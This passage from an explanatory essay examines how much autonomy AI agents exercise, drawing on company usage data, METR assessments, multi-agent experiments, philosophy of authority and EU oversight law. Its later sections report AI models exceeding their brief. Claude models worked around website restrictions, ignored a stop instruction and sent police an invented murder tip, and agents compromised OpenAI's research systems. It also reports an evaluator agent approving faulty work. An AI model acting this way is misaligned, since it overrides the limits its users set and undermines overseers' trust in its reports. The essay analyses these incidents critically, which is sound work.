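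Almost half of these actions were in software engineering, where users can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic expects that people may be slower to let agents work on their own in fields such as law, where checking the work can take as much expertise as doing it.

### Deployment overhang and METR's task-length measure

Anthropic concludes from these records that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. One of its arguments is that the longest turns grew steadily, whereas they should have jumped with each new release if better models were the only cause. The steady growth suggests that users were gradually learning to trust abilities the models already had.

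The argument is reasonable but not decisive. If people take weeks to try a new model on larger jobs, sudden improvements in the models could still produce smooth growth in the length of turns.

Anthropic's other evidence is a comparison with a well-known measure from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, rated tasks by how long skilled people need to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people from one second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each one, and fitted this curve to the results:

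P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Test designers use the same kind of formula for human ability, and in this version the difficulty is the logarithm of *t*.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, meaning it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile of turn length was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the figures directly, because the first measures the time a person would need and the second measures how long Claude ran. If an agent completes five hours of human work in 42 minutes, the difference between the two figures is not evidence of unused ability.

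The 50% horizon is also a poor guide to how much work people should hand over. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Putting both numbers into the formula gives a β of about 0.58, so the model should succeed at about 71% of tasks that take a person an hour. A user who can't accept failure on three in ten of those tasks has a good reason to step in much sooner than the 50% horizon.

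How long a task takes also depends on who does it. When METR tested people on problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. The agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor five hours might therefore take a maintainer 17 minutes to an hour, and the maintainer is often the one deciding whether to delegate it.

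METR's tasks also need little direction by design. Each has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and the requirements don't change partway through. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those where the agent has to seek out information or gets no clear feedback, but results on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates.

The numbers for Opus 4.5 are about a year old and came from a small set of long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's January 2026 update increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Larger samples make the time horizon more precise, but it still doesn't measure how long an agent should run without a person.

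There is probably still some overhang, meaning a gap between what agents could do alone and what they actually do alone. A new user who approves every harmless command, for example, is probably supervising more than necessary. But people leave part of this gap on purpose. A solicitor who reads the first translated lease before letting the agent start the second has a good reason to make it wait.

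People have since begun to delegate bigger jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 80.6% of users had requested work that would take a person more than half an hour, and 70.2% had requested work that would take more than an hour. Requests for over eight hours' work grew fastest, though from a low base. Both percentages count anyone who made even one such request, whether or not the agent finished the job. At OpenAI itself, the heaviest 1% of daily users were running more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June. That averages at least two and a half agents working around the clock, and nobody could approve every action at that pace.

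### Agents in OpenAI's research teams

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people had worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, not the amount of work a person does in a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work, and notes that this includes agents running in parallel and agents that other agents started. If a researcher has four agents work on the same fault and keeps the best fix, the running time of all four counts. An agent that takes two hours to do a job adds twice as much to the total as one that takes an hour.

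OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The rest succeeded without any, which is impressive for tasks of that length.

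An intervention doesn't prove that the agent needed help. The person may have been impatient, preferred a different style, or pointed out an error the agent was about to find. Comparing tasks with and without interventions can't show whether the agent needed help either, because people tend to step in when something looks wrong.

Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and get into serious trouble on 40 of them. A person intervenes in all 40 and rescues half. Of the other 60, 54 succeed. The success rate is then 50% with an intervention and 90% without, so the interventions appear harmful, even though all 40 tasks would have failed without them. It is just as easy to overstate the value of interventions. If the person had intervened in 20 tasks that were already going well, the records would still show 20 successes with human help.

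A fair test of how much intervening helps would save the agent's state when someone intervenes, run one copy with the person's message and one without it, and compare the results over many tasks. Neither company's usage figures come from such a test, so they show that people redirect agents often, but not how much this improves the work.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

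This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI measured output in tokens and a plan takes few of them. If an agent writes a 200-word plan followed by 20,000 words of code, planning makes up about 1% of its output, even if the plan determined everything else. Better evidence is OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. That describes how the company divides the work, but it doesn't show that agents would choose badly if OpenAI let them.

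Both companies sell agents, and customers who let agents run for longer usually buy more computing. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have also argued that models can already do more than people ask of them. OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, an essay for business customers that also explains how usage-based pricing lets them spend more as they find more value. These commercial interests don't make the numbers false, and a company interested only in sales would probably not have disclosed that most of its longer successes needed a person. But the companies chose what to measure, and running time looks better when customers buy more.

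### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most recent evidence comes from METR, an outside group with access to Anthropic's internal records. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions but leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

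Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, according to findings thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the increase. It heard that AI contributes mainly by assisting people, and less by working entirely alone. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training a model.

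Anthropic's employees estimated their own gains to be much higher. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such answers are hard to trust. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted that people find it difficult to answer such surveys accurately.

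Counts of code also need careful interpretation. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this can't mean eight times as much research. Assuming each line of code is as good as before, Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

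Exaggeration may explain most of the gap between a twelvefold gain for individuals and a roughly twofold gain in the models' progress, but the gap could also arise if the twelvefold gain is real and applies to only part of the job. Suppose a researcher spends half the day writing code and running experiments, and the other half choosing what to try and judging the results. If agents make the first half 12 times faster and leave the second unchanged, a day's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54 days, so the researcher works about 1.85 times as fast. Even if agents did the first half instantly, the researcher would work only twice as fast.

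The even split is hypothetical, and METR doesn't explain the gap this way. It found no convincing sign that algorithms, computing power or data would hold back progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. If researchers spend much of their time choosing and judging, agents would have to take over some of that work to produce a much larger gain. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

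## Can machines take over the directing, and who should hold it?

Agents already direct other agents. An engineer at Anthropic built a system in which a person types a request of one to four sentences and three agents running on Claude plan, build and test the program. In one run, the request was one sentence asking for a program that lets people make retro video games. The planner agent turned it into a specification with 16 features, including music and sound effects, which the request had not mentioned. The generator agent wrote the code in stages. Before each stage, it had to agree with the evaluator agent on what would count as finished. For the level editor stage, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would and sent the generator a list of faults.

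After that first sentence, the agents did the instructing, evaluating and re-tasking. A single agent given the same sentence produced a game whose characters didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a game the engineer could play, but it cost more than 20 times as much.

The evaluator needed a lot of human help before it was useful. Agents tend to praise their own work, so the engineer had a separate agent do the judging, but at first it found real faults and then approved the work anyway. The engineer read its logs, picked out verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt. The grading became acceptable after several rounds of this. In a related web design experiment, the evaluator's scores generally rose with each version, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last.

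Claude Opus 4.6, a better model, made some of these arrangements unnecessary. The engineer dropped the stages and had the evaluator check the program once, at the end. On tasks the model could do reliably alone, the evaluator was a waste of money. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator built a program with fewer features.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tried a similar division of labour on a much larger scale, with hundreds of agents spending a week building a web browser without human intervention. Planner agents created the tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Fortune (2026) reports that the browser was expensive, buggy and incomplete. The Decoder describes a later version of the system in which planners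 write no code and workers do no planning, so no agent has to keep track of both the overall goal and the current detail.

### Where a chain of delegation ends

In the game-maker project, it is easy to trace a decision back to the human engineer. If the evaluator rejected a feature, the feature had failed a criterion that two agents had agreed on, working from the planner's specification. The planner had worked from a sentence the engineer wrote and from the engineer's standing instructions to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI features.

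The software doesn't require every chain to end with a person's request. The agents that Szeider left without a task still found things to do, guided by their training and a loosely worded prompt. One of them could have enlisted other agents to help. Somebody would have switched on the first agent, but might not have wanted or foreseen any of the work that followed.

People can still insist that somebody is accountable for the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, treats delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting a job into parts. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a way to record both authority and responsibility. Each agent would have a human owner, who would issue it a digital credential that other agents can't forge or use. In the paper's example, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between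 two set times. The record would show who is accountable for a trade, but not whether Alice would have wanted it.

Long chains of agents can also distort the original request. Organisation theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that employees who accept a manager's authority will carry out without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues argue that for current models this range covers any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass from agent to agent unchallenged. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving the client's meaning and nobody checks, the chance that the meaning is still intact is 77% after five handovers and 60% after ten. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question orders that are allowed but ambiguous, and to ask a person if necessary.

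### Agents that act before anyone asks

In 2025, agents sold to the public mostly waited for requests. Isa Fulford, who worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that the user started every task and that future agents should act without being asked. A few months later, her colleague Fidji Simo told VentureBeat that most agents still had to be told what to do.

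OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents, in September 2026. A Dot can read a user's email, calendar and files if the user connects them. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* mentions a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The tester's Dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request after the user agrees.

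The Dot took over the job of noticing that something needed doing, which a better prompt or a more skilful model would not have done for the freelancer. It could do this because it had access to the freelancer's affairs. OpenLife's agents were poor at finding problems worth solving, but they had to look among strangers on the internet, whereas a Dot can look through one person's unpaid invoices. OpenAI chose these examples, and they don't show how many useless suggestions Dots also made.

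Dots have much more freedom to read than to act. When a Dot has no assigned task, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research. In that mode, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, it can read from connected apps but can't send messages, change anything in the apps or control a browser. For other work, it has built-in rules about when to ask for approval, and users can add their own. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users set a Dot's goals and define what it may do alone, and a separate check takes place before it acts. By December, OpenAI had made Dots less likely to ask again for permission the user had already given, but users still had to approve every purchase.

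### Services, tools and agents

Drexler argues that people can keep this kind of control as systems become more capable, because advanced AI can take the form of many services, each doing a task in a limited time with limited resources. One service would develop new services, so the whole collection could keep improving without any single system whose goal is to improve itself. Some services would be agents, such as a driverless car, which has to plan and make decisions but has a limited job.

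Drexler tests the idea on a hard case, military planning. He expects that even an AI far better than any general at tactics and strategy would still present options to the people in command, because they wouldn't want to give up their power or have a system guess what they want. They could tell it how much harm to civilians and damage to international opinion they would accept for a given military gain, and ask for several plans within those limits. Strategy unfolds slowly enough to leave time for this.

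*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, is the best-known case against relying on tool AIs, which give people information and leave the action to them. Gwern first argues on economic grounds that a firm whose AI acts directly will beat a firm whose AI only advises, because having a person approve each step slows the system down. In stock trading, for example, the price has already changed by the time a trader reads the program's advice.

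The second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run, how long to think about a problem and when to use other software will learn more and answer better than one that passively receives data and returns predictions. So even people who only want good answers would have a reason to build an agent.

Gwern has been right about the direction of the market. The coding models of 2021 completed a programmer's line, and their successors run commands, read the results and try again. Dots are a further step. But Gwern explains why people would let a system choose its actions, which is different from letting it choose its goals. For example, a trading program can buy and sell shares thousands of times a second without approval, but its owner set the goal of making money from them.

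Drexler's argument also has a gap. Commanders and chief executives have an obvious motive to keep the big decisions, but nobody has the same motive to keep the thousands of small ones, which can add up to a big one. If agents choose every supplier, price and advertisement for a shop, they may determine what kind of shop it is even though the owner still officially sets its strategy.

### How soon could AI run its own research?

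Handing direction over to machines has been discussed most in AI research, partly because AI companies are trying to do it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans* describes this as a system that would come up with research questions and run experiments with less supervision. OpenAI says it would work "under human supervision".

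The case for expecting this soon rests on the agents' rising success rates and how quickly they have taken over work inside OpenAI. Several teams there held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, which OpenAI links to the agents' skill at such troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards the 2028 goal.

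Predictions that a task needs human judgement have also often been wrong. Drexler recalls a senior person at DeepMind saying that people would have to keep choosing hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training a network. DeepMind then published a paper in which an automated method chose them better than people did.

The same OpenAI announcement includes reasons to expect a longer wait. As agents take over some tasks, the hardest ones to automate take up more of the researchers' time and limit the overall pace. Computing power may also become a tighter limit. Most of the agents' longer successes had still involved human intervention, so the agents were far from running a research programme themselves.

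Much depends on whether models can learn to choose research questions the way they learned to code. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, so a model in training can make millions of attempts. Finding out whether a research question was good may take months, so there are far fewer results to learn from. But a model could learn from the records of thousands of past projects, and agents that run experiments faster will find out sooner which questions were worth asking. Nobody has published evidence that settles this.

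The date also depends on what people allow. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) on its newest models intended for release. In August it placed further restrictions on a model called Astra, which showed early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Computing for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but researchers made up about 85% of the fall by moving computing to other models. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement, and that being able to build useful research automation doesn't make rapid self-improvement desirable.

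### Knowing best and having the right to decide

Suppose an agent manages a block of flats and correctly predicts that the owner would be richer and happier in five years if they sold it. The agent still has no right to sell it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better than everyone else what ought to happen is enough to entitle someone to make others go along with it.

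Joseph Raz gave expertise a larger role in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). For Raz, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second will do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, by following the first person's directives than by deciding for themselves. By this test, a patient has good reason to take the dose a pharmacist sets, and a machine that reliably set better doses than any pharmacist would seem to qualify too. But Raz excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. That probably rules out choosing whom to marry but not choosing a dose, and people will disagree about selling the family home.

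On either view, a person can give a machine authority that it doesn't get from being clever. The owner could authorize the agent to sell if anyone offers more than a certain price. But the owner can't give it powers that the owner lacks, such as the power to cancel the tenants' rights. Decisions that bind many people are harder still to delegate, because a single owner or company can't consent on everyone's behalf.

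Keeping people in charge doesn't settle which people should be in charge. Drexler worries less about whether companies will produce AI that does what they want than about whether what they want is good for everyone else. Machines already direct some workers. Tomašev and colleagues cite ride-hailing and delivery firms whose software assigns jobs, sets targets and enforces rules. They also cite a growing body of research that links such systems to stress and worse jobs. The firms' managers control these systems, while the drivers have little say.

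### Autonomy as a design decision

Several researchers have proposed that designers should choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out two scales in *Levels of AGI* (2023). One rates a system's performance from "emerging" to "superhuman" by comparing it with people. The other rates its autonomy, from a tool that a person fully controls, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that works alone. Higher performance makes more autonomy possible, but people may still prefer less of it, as when a pupil wants to learn to write essays rather than have the system write them.

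Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user. Applied to a solicitor with forty leases to translate, they would look roughly like this:

| User's role | What the solicitor does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Decides each step and calls on the agent for particular passages |
| Collaborator | Plans and translates alongside the agent, with either able to take over |
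| Consultant | Answers when the agent, which leads the work, asks about preferences or legal terms |
| Approver | Approves only risky steps or ones agreed in advance, such as sending a translation to the court |
| Observer | Watches the agent's progress and can stop it |

The same model could work at any of these levels. A developer can build an agent to stop after each lease even if it could translate all forty alone. The three researchers also suggest that outside bodies could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Commercial products already let customers make some of these choices. With Presence, an OpenAI product for businesses, each agent starts with a specific job, such as resolving billing issues, and the customer decides what it may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over.

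OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, requires an agent to work within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, including cost and access to data, and when the agent must stop to ask. It must also include a time after which the agent stops unless somebody renews the scope. An agent that directs other agents is responsible for keeping their work within the scope.

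Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists staying within what one has been asked and authorised to do as one standard of a good professional. Claude may object to a decision but should respect it if it is the user's to make. On long jobs, it should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are easy to undo. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. If another agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved the action, not as the approval itself.

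### When models exceed their brief

Models don't always follow such rules. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions that Claude models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The constitution already instructed Claude to stop in such cases and report that it couldn't see a way to do the task.

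In one of the cases, a model broke an instruction to stop before the last step of an online form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another, a model practising on randomly chosen web pages sent a police department an invented tip about a murder. Its instructions banned logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms, although almost anyone would have known not to submit this one. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

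Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic judged these cases to have had minimal real-world impact. The cases are good evidence that models sometimes go beyond what they were asked to do. They are not a reliable guide to how often this happens, because Anthropic found and described them itself and the reports don't give the total number of runs.

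Training was part of the cause. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations*, Anthropic is removing or repairing training exercises that rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools. A model that learns to finish the job whatever happens will be more useful on many tasks but worse at knowing when to give up. Anthropic also concluded that training alone may not be enough. It cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations and built tools to block unsafe actions automatically. In a test, the tools stopped every reported case, though Anthropic's engineers already knew about those cases.

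People contributed to some of the failures. In more serious incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, models gained access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the exposure to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

### What European law requires

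The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. With some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification by remote face recognition until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

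High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether people can repay a loan. Translating a lease for a client is not normally one of them. Lawmakers postponed the duties in 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of SCHUFA, a German agency that calculated credit scores for banks. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated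 decision if the bank relied on it heavily, even if a bank employee handled the final step.

Ghaffary reports that the Trump administration responded to Anthropic's October disclosures by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. The US requirement applies after an incident, while the European duties are meant to let a person prevent one.

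### The case against approving everything

Neither European law requires a person to approve every action, and there are good reasons not to require it. The first is that checking takes time and money. If a job takes 300 actions and a person spends two minutes checking each, the checking takes ten hours, which may be longer than doing the job by hand. Tomašev and colleagues point out that careful monitoring of high-stakes work can be expensive enough to make a human worker cheaper than an agent.

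Delay can also do harm. An agent that finds a security hole at midnight shouldn't leave it open until someone wakes up. Waymo's taxis blocked junctions in San Francisco partly because they were waiting for people to answer.

The third objection is that approval often means very little. Someone who has seen 299 harmless requests is unlikely to read the 300th with care. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and finds little evidence that people can do the job these policies give them. People defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. Green argues that the policies can make matters worse by making a flawed system look safe and letting its makers and the agencies that use it blame whoever clicked "approve". Green wants agencies to show that a system is suitable, and that oversight of it works, before they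 adopt it.

Managers of people know a version of this problem as span of control, the number of workers one person can supervise well. Tomašev and colleagues want researchers to find the equivalent number for agents, and expect it to vary with the task. If each agent asks a question every hour that takes five minutes to answer, a supervisor with twelve agents has no time left to look for problems the agents haven't raised.

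These objections are reasons not to make people approve everything, but they don't show that people should stop setting goals and limits, which takes far less time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest more oversight when an action can't be undone, the result is hard to check, or success is a matter of preference. By that standard, an agent could draft all forty leases without approval, since a bad draft is easy to replace. It should ask before emailing a tenant, and the owner should decide whether to sell the building.

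People can approve a whole class of actions at once by setting limits in advance, like Alice's $50,000. But like any contract, these limits leave things out, as the police tip showed. Somebody therefore has to review what agents did both within and outside their limits, and change the limits when they no longer match what people want.
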